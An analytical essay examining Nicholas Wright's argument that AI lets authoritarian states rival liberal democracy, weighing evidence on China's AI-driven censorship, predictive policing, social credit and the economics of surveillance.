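# Nicholas Wright's argument that AI makes digital authoritarianism a rival to liberal democracy

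## What Wright claimed, and where he claimed it

In "How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order", published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2018, the British neuroscientist Nicholas Wright argued that artificial intelligence (AI) gives authoritarian governments a plausible alternative to liberal democracy for the first time since the end of the Cold War. For decades, Wright wrote, most political theorists had believed that a country had to free its people to prosper. Some repressive countries grew for a time, but on this view authoritarian rule led to stagnation in the long run. Wright thought AI might let big, economically advanced states make their citizens rich while keeping control over them. He called such a system digital authoritarianism. He expected its struggle with liberal democracy to define the twenty-first century, much as the contest among liberal democracy, fascism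 and communism had defined the twentieth.

Wright worked as a neurology doctor in Oxford and London, earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, and later moved into nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. He has advised the Pentagon's Joint Staff for over a decade, according to *Nicholas Wright*, a profile by INSS, an institute of the US National Defense University.

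### Why he chose political regimes

The essay begins by complaining that the AI debate of the time focused on the singularity, the point at which an AI exceeds human intelligence and escapes human control, and on machines replacing workers. Wright wanted the debate to include how AI affects the way governments rule. A year later he sorted the challenges into three groups in *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2019), by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, a book he edited and whose first four chapters he wrote. "Global order" there means the institutions around which states' expectations converge and the distribution of power among states. AI could disturb that order through competition between types of regime, changes in how economies produce things, and the singularity. Wright also puts the possible blow to people's sense of themselves in the third group.

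Wright concentrated on AI's effects on regimes because they had received by far the least attention. That is a good reason to write about them, but it isn't evidence that they are large. To argue that they are, he relies mostly on history: fascism and communism once looked like workable ways to run big industrial societies, and rivalry over them shaped world politics. He also thinks people overrate the novelty of the industrial changes. He sees drivers who lose work to self-driving cars as being in much the same position as shop workers who lost their jobs to Amazon. He allows that a singularity may come this century and compares it to nuclear weapons, a danger to manage as best one can. But nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, and he sees limits to how much anyone can usefully plan for it.

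### What makes a regime "digital"

A domestic political regime, in Wright's usage, is more than a government. It includes the institutions of the state and the ways in which these deal with the rest of society. He sorts regimes into three types, using textbook definitions:

- **Liberal democracy** is rule through regular, competitive elections with universal suffrage, under legal and institutional limits that protect citizens from the state.
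- **Authoritarian** government comes from above and exercises authority regardless of popular consent. It differs from totalitarianism in that it may tolerate a good deal of economic, religious and other freedom.
- **Hybrid regimes** combine features of both. Wright's main case is Russia, with its contested elections and many restrictions on taking part in them. He stresses that such regimes are often stable and need not be on their way to anything else.

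A regime of any type becomes digital when the way it functions depends critically on what digital technologies make possible. By this definition, the United States, Russia and China are all becoming digital. Wright singles out digital authoritarianism as the largest departure from the past because the AI of the 2010s had improved most at perceptual tasks, such as recognising faces and speech, which a surveillance state needs.

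Wright describes an authoritarian regime that wants its engineers and shopkeepers left alone, up to a point. The tolerance in his definition matters to his argument because a regime that tried to direct everything would have no use for selective control.

### The argument in five premises

Wright does not number his steps, but across the essay and the book they come to this:

1. No large industrial state has, for many decades, sustainably made its citizens rich without some accommodation with liberal democracy. "Rich" means income per head. In an endnote to his third chapter Wright deals with two obvious counterexamples. He sets Singapore aside as a tiny city state with an extraordinary first leader, Lee Kuan Yew. China's rise he calls remarkable, but he sees no clear path for it beyond middle income without further opening and liberalisation.
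2. AI makes control of a population both effective and affordable, through selective censorship and through predictive control, which means using data about individuals to find likely dissenters before they act.
3. Control of this kind leaves the economy free enough to grow, since useful information still flows. AI may also improve central planning.
4. China can build such a system and is building it. Wright points to the Great Firewall, the country's internet filter, as proof that Beijing can deliver huge computing projects. He adds an internal security budget of at least $196 billion in 2017, strong AI expertise, and smartphone ownership near Western levels.
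5. Other governments can buy the system or copy it.

His conclusion is that a new international contest between political systems will follow.

Wright's argument depends heavily on the first premise, which rests on few cases. With Singapore excluded because of its size, China is the obvious country that could break the rule, and Wright also bases his fourth premise on China. If China does grow rich under one-party rule, that would fit his thesis, but it would be equally consistent with the old belief having been wrong all along and AI having had little to do with it. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence that AI-based control, rather than trade or ordinary industrial policy, made the difference.

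On the fourth premise, Wright concedes that having the ability does not mean having the intention. He cites China's 2017 AI plan, which gives the technology an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable, as a sign of the government's intention. In the book he adds that intention may not matter much, because if Beijing comes to depend on these systems step by step, it will end up with a digital authoritarian regime whether or not anyone planned it.

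Wright hedges his conclusion heavily, calling the model "plausible" and writing that there is "no guarantee" it will work in the long run. He then argues that it may not need to. If governments see a viable alternative to liberal democracy, they will feel no pressure to liberalise, and even a failing attempt could last a long time. He notes that fascism and communism collapsed only after thorough attempts to put them into practice.

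The thesis is harder to refute because the contest depends on what rulers believe. A long slump in China would weaken the third premise without ending the contest. For the same reason, the existence of a contest is no evidence that the model makes anyone rich. The relevant evidence is now whether governments decline to liberalise because they think AI has made it unnecessary, which is much harder to observe than a contract for cameras.

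Wright thought the established democracies were unlikely to be won over to digital authoritarianism. He suggested that a visible authoritarian rival might even strengthen them by giving citizens a concrete reason to care about dull questions of data policy.

### Waves and reverse waves

In the book, Wright places digital authoritarianism in a longer history that he borrows from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In 1991 Huntington described three waves in which democracy spread. Each of the first two was followed by a reverse wave in which it shrank. Wright adds a third reversal and observes that each earlier one brought a new form of authoritarian rule.

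| Wave of democracy | Reverse wave | New form of authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1820s–1926, some 29 democracies | 1922–1942, down to 12 | Fascism, with a mass base, an ideology and a party that tried to control most of society |
| 1945–1960s, a peak of 36 in 1962 | 1960–1975, down to 30 | Bureaucratic authoritarianism, a lasting and institutional kind of military rule in Latin America |
| 1974–2006, at least 30 countries turning democratic by 1990 | From about 2006 | Digital authoritarianism |

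Huntington had speculated that a third reverse wave might involve an "electronic dictatorship", which Wright finds remarkable. Still, two earlier cases are little evidence of a pattern. Wright does not claim that AI started the reversal, and by his own dates it could not have, because he puts the decisive improvement in AI at around 2012, some six years after he says democracy stopped advancing. He argues that AI gives authoritarians a story about the future, a tangible reason to think that this time they can match the democracies in making people rich. Whether there was a reversal at all was open to dispute, and in an endnote he refers readers to Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who argued in 2015 that democracy had held steady.

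### How the thesis changed

The essay grew into a white paper, published in December 2018 for Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a branch of the Joint Staff that brings in outside experts. Erickson (2019) reproduced its executive summary in *New Pentagon-Sponsored White Paper*. Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, published the book in October 2019. The white paper and the book have the same 24 contributors, and the book's introduction repeats the executive summary almost word for word, so most of the revision to the main thesis happened in the five months between the essay and the white paper.

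Wright later softened his prediction. In July he wrote that the struggle was "set to define" the century; by December he was asking how it "may" define and shape it, and adding that relative military and economic power also matter deeply. His account of Russia also changed. In the essay, Russia buys Chinese equipment and joins China in opposing a borderless internet. In the white paper, it has its own hybrid model, whose techniques are spreading. This widened the thesis beyond AI, since Russia relies much less on technical censorship and more on steering what people read and believe. Jaclyn Kerr, who wrote the book's chapter on the Russian model, thought many countries would find it easier to imitate than China's.

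Wright also reconsidered the word "ideological". In the essay, he predicts "a new ideological competition". Eight days after it appeared, Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* (2018) quoted him as saying, "It's not a new ideology." He explained that China was exporting a system of control, which was unlike exporting communism. In the book, he settles on "model". He defines an ideology there as something that explains the existing order, pictures a good society and sets out how to reach it. He doubts that competition between models is best described as ideological, though it shares some of the same features. The correction seems right, and it affects the fifth premise, because a government can buy the cameras without adopting the doctrine.

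Of the book's 27 chapters, the last five are fiction, art and essays from the humanities, and several of the others give reasons to doubt the argument of Wright, the editor. Shazeda Ahmed, who studied Chinese cities where officials and technology companies pool data to rate people's trustworthiness, found huge technical and administrative obstacles. James Lewis listed five factors that would limit the Chinese model's influence. Rachel Esplin Odell argued that insecurity drives the Communist Party's authoritarianism, and that Western observers wrongly read it into China's aims abroad. Wright deserves some credit for including these chapters, and citing Ahmed and colleagues as a single endorsement of his thesis misreads the book.

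The pandemic made Wright more willing to accept surveillance in democracies. In 2018 he had urged them to limit domestic surveillance rigorously. But in *Coronavirus and the Future of Surveillance*, an April 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay available in Majalla's reprint, he told them to be "unafraid" of sharpening their powers of surveillance for public health. He called this "democratic surveillance" and wanted strict limits on it, with health data held apart from other records. The appeal of China's model had also shifted, from prosperity to competence in an emergency. Yet two of his own examples, South Korea and Taiwan, were democracies that tracked people intrusively and kept the virus in check, so heavy surveillance alone does not distinguish authoritarian states from democracies.

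Wright's August 2020 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, turns to fragile democracies such as Hungary, Poland and Kenya, and to what civil society could do there. It defines a digital authoritarian regime more narrowly, as one in which digital technologies enable key aspects of repression and social control, and no longer includes economic planning. The claim about growth, the boldest part of the 2018 essay, is now close to a background assumption, reduced to little more than a sentence on how selective censorship spares productive activity.

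Wright's two books of 2025 are about war. He edited *Human, Machine, War* (2025) with Miklaucic and Veazie, and wrote chapters on enhancing and degrading human performance. *Warhead* is about the brain in conflict. An excerpt from it, *Brain on the battlefield* (Wright, 2026), lists three ways democracies can lose "in our time" and puts defeat in a big conventional war first. *The War in Your Head*, his own summary of the book, discusses China's factories, drones and navy, and how peaceful an AI could ever be. He still thinks democracy's dominance is insecure, but the summary doesn't mention AI helping repressive states grow rich.

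### Who took it up

The American military was the clearest adopter of Wright's argument. Strategic Multilayer Assessment hosted a talk by Wright in autumn 2018. NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018), the event notice, gives both 1 October and 1 November as the date and names the essay as the basis for the talk. The white paper followed within weeks. Alexus Grynkewich, the general who wrote the book's American preface, endorsed the thesis himself, writing that the competition for influence would likely be a defining feature of the century. The book also carries the usual notice that its contents are not official policy.

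The National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation that supports democratic groups abroad, published the August 2020 report in a series on authoritarian influence. The report again carried a notice that the views were the author's. *Foreign Affairs* named the original essay one of its ten best online pieces of 2018, according to the INSS profile.

Taiwan's defence ministry printed a Chinese translation of Wright's argument, *數位威權主義與自由主義民主之競爭* (2018), in the October 2018 issue of its journal of foreign military writing. The translation keeps his warning about surveillance but mistranslates the step that connects it to a contest between systems. Wright had written that governments with a viable alternative would feel no pressure to liberalise, whereas in the Chinese text some countries unleash the technology without hesitation.

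## How AI is supposed to make control cheap and precise

Wright thought that the costs of censorship and policing helped keep Soviet citizens poor, and that AI could make control cheaper and more precise. His essay gives four mechanisms: selective censorship, predictive control, self-censorship and a slow change in attitudes. A government can buy or build the first two, while the other two happen in citizens' minds and depend on people knowing that somebody may be watching.

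### The four mechanisms

Selective censorship means blocking politically dangerous speech while letting economically useful information through. A censor who blocks a whole foreign website also cuts engineers off from the technical manuals on it. Software that can read each page could remove calls to protest and leave the manuals up. Wright's early example is the Great Firewall, which gives Chinese users access to only part of the global internet.

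In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) describes a recent example of fine-grained censorship. After live microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and lifespans of 150 years in September 2025, a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's desktop but vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A second user tried the phrase and got the same result. A simple keyword filter could have done this, so the case is a better example of selective censorship than of AI.

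For predictive control, a government first collects broad data, the traces people leave on phones, platforms and cameras. It joins these to ground truth data, such as tax, medical and police records. An AI system then learns which patterns in the traces go with which outcomes in the records, and looks for the same patterns in people who have no record yet. Wright's commercial example is Smart Finance, a Chinese lender that reportedly judged borrowers by details such as their typing speed and battery charge. He thought the same method could identify likely tax evaders, or people likely to commit political offences. Amazon and Google use similar methods to target customers, but Wright points out that they have data from only some accounts and devices, whereas an authoritarian state could add bank statements, genetic tests and sexual-health clinic records.

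He also compares the method to medical AI that detects a disease before symptoms appear. The comparison is weaker than it looks because police who detain a woman for something she might do never find out whether she would have done it. They therefore can't correct the system the way doctors can once they learn which patients fell ill.

Wright thinks self-censorship was perhaps the most important disciplinary tool of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. People who know that their data may be used against them will avoid suspicious behaviour, including things they have only thought about doing. This works even if predictions of their behaviour are inaccurate, as long as people believe them.

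Wright takes his last mechanism from his own field. Making people do something can change what they think of it, and his standard example is that compulsory seatbelts changed attitudes to seatbelts. He also cites salespeople, who make a small request before a large one, and Chinese captors in the Korean War, who got American prisoners to argue for positions they didn't hold. If a phone can record how long its owner looks at each part of the screen, the owner has to act like a responsible citizen all day, and Wright expects some of the act to turn into belief.

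This is the least convincing of the four. Nobody had to hide an opinion to wear a seatbelt. Someone who praises the party because a camera is running has an easy explanation for her behaviour, so she has less reason to change her mind. The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) start from the opposite idea in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They assume that people feign loyalty and keep their grievances, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Both surely happen, but Wright offers no evidence about which happens more under surveillance.

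### What AI could and couldn't do in 2018

Wright set out the technical basis in the first chapter of the 2019 book by Ahmed and colleagues. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on 1.2 million labelled images and roughly halved the previous best error rate on a hard object-recognition test. More powerful computers and better algorithms helped, but the researchers also needed that huge set of labelled images. The AI that followed was good at perception and at making decisions in tightly bounded tasks with plenty of data, such as the board game Go.

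The technology needed enormous amounts of data, often labelled by hand, and it handled context badly. Wright's example is a system with too little common sense to work out whether a baby is more likely to be holding a toothbrush or a gun. He concluded that surveillance would stay only partly automated for the foreseeable future, because many people would have to label data and judge doubtful cases even if the best technology of the day worked perfectly. He expected the next five years to be spent mostly on pilots and building datasets.

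Wright cared so much about government records because AI needs labeled data. A person's tax file or criminal record serves as a label for their phone data. The need for labels also made Xinjiang, the western region where China monitors its Uyghur population most heavily, valuable, since police could train algorithms on the detailed data from there and use them elsewhere.

All this is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI makes control cheap. Wright answered that a state could build its systems with a large human staff, then reduce or redeploy that staff as the AI improved.

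### What language models changed

Language models eased both limits. They learn from vast amounts of ordinary, unlabelled text, and they can use the surrounding conversation to interpret a remark. The fullest account of how China has used them is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship and can scan, flag and delete posts within seconds.

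Human reviewers still worked alongside the software. Ryan and colleagues read about 100 job advertisements for content reviewers posted in 2025 and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a sense for news. Reviewers dealt with satire, coded language and shifts in what the party considered sensitive. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low for white-collar work in a Chinese city. Many advertisements also asked reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it. In effect, the reviewers were helping to automate their own jobs, much as Wright had foreseen. Ryan and colleagues expect the need for reviewers to shrink, and models have improved considerably since the advertisements appeared.

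Data is still scarce in smaller languages. Commercial models such as DeepSeek handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for reliable monitoring, and companies have little reason to fix this, so the state is paying for models that can monitor these languages.

It is hard to say whether AI has made control cheaper. Chinese law makes platforms censor their own users, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance now sell censorship software to smaller firms. This makes compliance cheaper and keeps much of the cost out of the government's budget. Law thinks it unclear whether AI has cut total public spending. He cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. That figure is too old to show how language models affect spending, but it shows that control was still far from cheap after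 several years of the AI Wright was describing.

Police forces have adopted language models too. In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that pools data from across the city, and many local police bureaus announced similar steps that year. One in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said it used its system to analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles. These claims come from the buyers, who have an incentive to appear modern. Ryan and colleagues judged that city brains were still at a fairly early stage in using generative AI.

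### The arithmetic of looking for dissidents

Even a very good system can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 1,000 would organise dissent if left alone. A system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would organise dissent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Would not | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
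| Everyone | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, about 8%. The innocent so outnumber the guilty that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian use a harsher example, with ten real threats in a million people and a system that is 99% accurate, where roughly one flag in a thousand is right.

Their conclusion that this sort of prediction will always fail a dictator, however much processing power is available, goes too far. In the example above, if the system wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent people instead of 1%, about 90% of the people it flagged would be organisers. A second check would also help. If police ran the 10,890 flagged people through another test with the original error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 810 organisers and about 100 others would remain. Such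 independence is hard to achieve, because a second algorithm trained on the same data would tend to repeat the same mistakes, but police could get different information by visiting the person or talking to a neighbour.

A regime might also accept the 8%, because the system has narrowed the search from a million people to about 11,000 while keeping nine-tenths of the organisers in the pool. If an officer spends one working day on each flag, checking them all would take roughly 50 officers a year. At the same rates, a country of 1.4 billion would produce about 15 million flags and need some 70,000 officers for a year, which a state like China could afford, at least for a single round. If the follow-up is a warning at the door, even a wrong flag has some use to the police, since it frightens an innocent person into being more careful.

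The more serious harm from wrongly flagging people is political. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it teaches people that obedience does not keep them safe, which gives them less reason to obey. They also describe a regime that alternates between strictness and leniency, with officials lowering the threshold for suspicion before a sensitive date and raising it again when too many people complain. How much resentment the police can withstand depends a lot on whom they flag. In Xinjiang, the authorities tolerated many errors.

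### How much of it China has built

Wright cites China's internal security budget as part of the case that it can build such a system. The budget rose by 12% in 2017, and he guessed that new data platforms "probably" accounted for much of the rise. The budget is good evidence that China can pay for surveillance, but it fits poorly with a theory that surveillance becomes cheap.

The AI plan that Wright read as a sign of intention also mentions using AI to "grasp group cognition". More recent evidence suggests the same intention. European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* describes a Politburo session on 28 November 2025 at which the party's top leadership embraced AI as a tool for controlling the internet.

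Xinjiang is the closest example of predictive control in practice. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that combined many kinds of data about each resident and marked some people as high risk. In his August 2020 report, Wright quotes the principle "one person, one file" from leaked documents about the region's camps. This is the combination of broad data and ground truth data that he described, and Xinjiang shows that a state can achieve it. But Xinjiang doesn't show that such control is precise. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of the platform misidentified people or wrongly rated them as high risk, and police had orders to follow it without question. Forced phone apps and mass detention are also much harsher and less selective than the control Wright thought would leave an economy free to grow.

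His other main example, social credit, is weak. In 2018 Wright wrote that the scheme would compute a single grade for every citizen's conduct. In her chapter of the 2019 book, Shazeda Ahmed calls the belief in a single score mistaken, and by then Wright had changed his wording to "various metrics". In her fieldwork, Ahmed found city projects that made little or no use of AI. In Suzhou, residents started with 100 "Osmanthus Points" and could reach 200 by giving blood or volunteering. In Fuzhou, people with a good rating could borrow an umbrella without a deposit. Those with low scores mostly just missed out on such perks, and people largely ignored the schemes.

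Wright's predictive control depends on combining data, which local bureaucracies were refusing to do. Officials complained of "information islands", meaning departments that would not share their records. A new cybersecurity law made some of them more reluctant, because they feared punishment if shared data leaked. In a survey of mayors at a conference on the subject, 81% thought it would probably take about another ten years to fully realise these "credit cities". By 2020 Wright was writing that social credit schemes had integrated data "with varying degrees of success".

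The Chinese systems that make the highest-stakes judgments about individuals now belong to police and prosecutors. Shanghai's 206 System, built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek, advises on whether to arrest or release a suspect. Two academics who had inside access to its data from 2018 to 2021 found that it used more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. But the people it assesses are already suspects. Identifying unknown future dissidents in a whole population is much harder, and Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is far less reliable at this than at confirming the identity of someone the police already have on file.

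### Obedient people make poor data

Wright's mechanisms also interfere with one another. Predictive control relies on a system that learns to recognize signs of dissent. If people know they are being monitored and hide those signs, the system has less data to learn from.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a government represses people, the less information there is in the data on which it trains its AI. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a model that a Chinese company had used to detect political sensitivity. The model was less accurate because its training data reflected what people dared to say after decades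 of censorship, and adding more of the same data barely helped. A censor needs the model most in times of crisis, but an abstract of the work in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that accuracy fell further at those times, when people reveal what they really think.

Accuracy did improve significantly when Yang added outside data, in this case posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, treat this as half of a two-way exchange, in which open societies supply useful data for repressive AI and censored text from autocracies can influence AI made in democracies. Law stresses that outside data has limits, because the coded language of Weibo may not resemble what people write on Western platforms. He advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly, so that censors can't collect their slang.

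Officials distort data too. *Juking the Stats*, a study of official figures in China, describes how a central government that can't afford to audit its subordinates monitors them through economic statistics, which gives them a reason to manipulate the numbers. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning can't fix data that people have falsified for political reasons, and that its biases will grow worse where few people can openly criticise the results. Farrell later called these plausibility claims and credited Yang with the actual evidence. The three were criticising the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had made a bolder argument than Wright's that AI favours dictatorship, but their objection applies to both arguments.

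Wright could reply that Yang tested the censorship of text, and that people can falsify a post more easily than a medical file or the location of a phone they need for work. Joining broad data to government records might therefore avoid some of the distortion caused by self-censorship. But the labels would still depend on officials, who decide which people go into the police files as troublemakers.

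Quiet censorship might also do less damage to the data. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) describes Margaret Roberts's distinction between censorship that works by fear and censorship that makes information harder to reach or floods people with propaganda. Only censorship by fear requires people to know about it. A government that silently drops messages gives its citizens less reason to watch what they say, so it loses less data, but it also gives up some of the deterrence that Wright expected from the Stasi effect.

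A commenter under Farrell's essay objected that the Chinese regime has survived since 1949 without especially good data on what people think, helped by local officials and informants who keep track of what people are saying.

### Informants and the protests of 2022

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that surveillance in China rests mainly on people, including police, party organisations and a large network of informants, and that technology supplements them. If Pei is right, Wright's four mechanisms describe an addition to an old system, and AI does not deserve credit for all of its success. The informants also make the data problem less damaging, because a neighbour may hear things that people would not post online.

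The combined system faced a hard test in 2022. Under China's zero-covid policy, a colour code on each person's phone determined where they could go. When savers in Henan province tried to travel to protest about frozen bank deposits, local officials reportedly turned their codes red. This form of digital control was very effective, and it required no prediction because the officials already knew who the savers were. In October, on a bridge in Beijing, a protester hung banners attacking Xi. In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for text filters to detect.

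The surveillance system did not prevent those protests. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of its covid rules, though economic and administrative strain was also pushing it to do so. Anastasopoulos and Lian take the episode as proof that a system tuned to individuals struggles with a grievance that everyone shares. But Ryan and colleagues recount that police later traced protesters who had covered their faces and had never dealt with an officer, and visited them at home to warn them against protesting again.

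So the police were much better at finding protesters afterwards than at stopping them beforehand. We can't judge from one large failure how often the system succeeds, since a protest that police prevent leaves little trace. The economists' study "AI-tocracy" did find that local purchases of facial recognition reduced later unrest.

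## Whether a controlled society can still grow rich

Wright's thesis holds only if a closely watched population keeps inventing, investing and trading. He makes two claims about this without separating them. The more modest one is that precise control damages an economy less than blunt repression, because selective censorship still lets engineers read their manuals. The bolder one is that AI helps a government run the economy itself. Wright supports this by citing Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who argued that authorities with enough information could direct an economy by planning and predicting market forces. Earlier plans were slow and treated everyone alike, but AI could let planners respond quickly and in detail to what customers want.

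Wright's thesis can hold without the planning claim, which he had dropped from his definition by 2020. A regime that polices politics and mostly leaves markets alone would still be a rival to liberal democracy if it grew rich. But if the planning claim were true, AI would do much more than remove an economic handicap, because it would give autocracies an advantage over democracies.

### Planning with more data

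A lasting objection to central planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Hayek argued that nobody has complete knowledge of what people want, what resources exist and how to use those resources to meet those wants. With that knowledge, finding the best plan would be a matter of calculation, but it is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is half-empty and could carry more cargo, and some of it is skill that its owner can't put into words.

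Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source has been lost or because someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and users everywhere economise without needing to know why. Some of the relevant knowledge doesn't exist until people choose. A manufacturer may find out how much she needs tin only when she has to decide whether to pay the new price.

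Hayek's objection was about the inputs to the calculation, so faster computers alone don't answer it. The best reply is that computing has changed the inputs too. Phones and payment platforms record choices as people make them, so people don't have to describe their preferences to a ministry. Machine learning can also pick up unspoken skills. Few people could write down how they recognise a face, but a neural network learns to do it from examples. Large companies also already plan on an enormous scale. Amazon, for example, moves stock to warehouses near the customers it expects to order.

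This reply does weaken Hayek's objection. A planner with Alibaba's data could probably forecast the demand for umbrellas very well. But that data shows what people buy when competing sellers set the prices. If a ministry set the prices and told factories what to make, the platform would record only how people responded to the ministry's choices, not what a rival might have offered them. Purchase records also don't show whether people want a product that nobody has made yet. And factory managers would have reasons to misreport their figures, much as officials distort the data on dissent. AI may well make planning better than it was in the Soviet Union, but that is a much weaker claim than that planning would be better than a market, for which Wright's essay offers only Ma's opinion.

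### Lewis's forecast and the argument about data

James Lewis disputed the planning claim in his chapter of the 2019 book. He thought China was imposing central direction on an innovation system that ran on markets and global supply chains. He argued that since 1979, Chinese technology had advanced faster when markets directed investment than when planners did. Despite massive state spending, the country still bought its most advanced chips abroad. Tighter political control also drove out money and talent. Lewis therefore expected Chinese innovation to slow relative to the United States. He acknowledged that the market-led approach isn't always better, and that which approach works best depends partly on how much non-commercial research a technology needs and how far it is from being ready to sell.

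He also denied that China had a data advantage. Alibaba and its peers had hundreds of millions of users, but mostly in China because foreigners distrusted them, while Facebook and Google had users worldwide and, by his estimate, twice as much data. He did think China's looser privacy rules might give it an edge.

Wright had already conceded the point about users in his chapter, but he argued that combining data matters more than the number of people it covers. Chinese apps such as WeChat bundle services that separate companies provide in the West, and the state can add ground truth data.

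That answer is strong on surveillance but weak on growth. Combined personal records help police and lenders, but they don't show anyone how to build a better turbine. Wright himself noted that Germany's AI strategy relies on data from factories and sophisticated machines, where citizens' files are irrelevant. Language models have since weakened both men's positions, because they are trained mainly on ordinary text.

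Lewis's forecast has been poor for AI and better for chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones of the time at reasoning tasks, and let anyone download it. Human Progress' *China nearly enters the World Bank's high income group* reproduces an assessment by the research publication Our World in Data that calls China a global leader in clean energy and AI. The strongest AI models are still American, but China's progress in AI has not slowed as Lewis expected. The weakness he identified in chips persisted. DeepSeek had trained on processors from the American company Nvidia, and in 2025 Chinese manufacturers still couldn't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

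Neither result clearly shows how well state direction works. American export controls caused part of the lag by keeping the best chips and machines out of China. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, which fits Lewis's view that China does best when private investors have freedom. He seems to have underestimated how much freedom the party would allow them.

### What police contracts did for AI companies

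The modest claim has better evidence, though that evidence is narrower than it first appears. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether repression and facial-recognition innovation reinforce each other in China. They combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, nearly three million government contracts, and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

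They first found that when unrest in a prefecture (usually a city with its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists also estimated the effect using only unrest that weather helped cause. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

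To test whether the technology worked, they compared prefectures that had different amounts of it when the weather favoured protest. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools also made no clear difference, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of well-run cities. But although the weather was close to random, the earlier purchases weren't, so some other difference between heavy and light buyers could explain part of the result. The one-quarter reduction is also only borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the analysis.

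Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is some of the most direct evidence for Wright's expectation that AI would save on police labour, though it doesn't show that total spending fell.

The suppliers gained as well. Within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with above-median recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of them were for commercial customers. Such companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract, in a place with similar unrest, came from another part of government, a big difference given that very few companies in the industry exported anything. The economists looked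 for harm to companies without contracts and found none.

One reason for these gains is access to data. A company that processes street video for the police can use the same footage, or an algorithm trained on it, in a product for shops. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022) compared companies that all had police contracts, to separate this benefit from the money and connections that any contract brings. Companies working for police in prefectures with an above-median number of high-resolution cameras, which gave them access to more video, released around two more commercial products over three years than the others. The two groups' output had shown no such difference before the contracts.

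This supports Wright against Lewis on one point, since government data has commercial value that counting users would miss. But street video is mostly what Wright calls broad data. The comparison measures the benefit of more cameras, and doesn't show whether combining their footage with tax or medical records would help a company develop products.

### From one industry to a whole economy

Facial recognition is perhaps the industry in China most likely to profit from repression, because the police are among its main customers. Its growth could therefore coincide with losses to the wider economy. Public money paid for the contracts, and the engineers might otherwise have worked on something more useful. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the boom in facial recognition came at the expense of other kinds of AI or of other fields. They also counted software products,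 which is a rough guide to economic value, although companies with more software did have higher market values.

They mention Soviet aerospace as another case of an undemocratic state promoting advanced technology that strengthened it. But the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit and still failed to make its citizens rich, a failure that Wright thinks AI could prevent.

Control does most of its economic damage outside the industries that sell it. A scientist loses access to a foreign website, or a founder keeps a company small to avoid attention. The economists cite Jack Ma, who dropped out of public view for months after angering the authorities, to show how exposed even China's most successful entrepreneurs are. They accept that such risks could outweigh the benefits they found.

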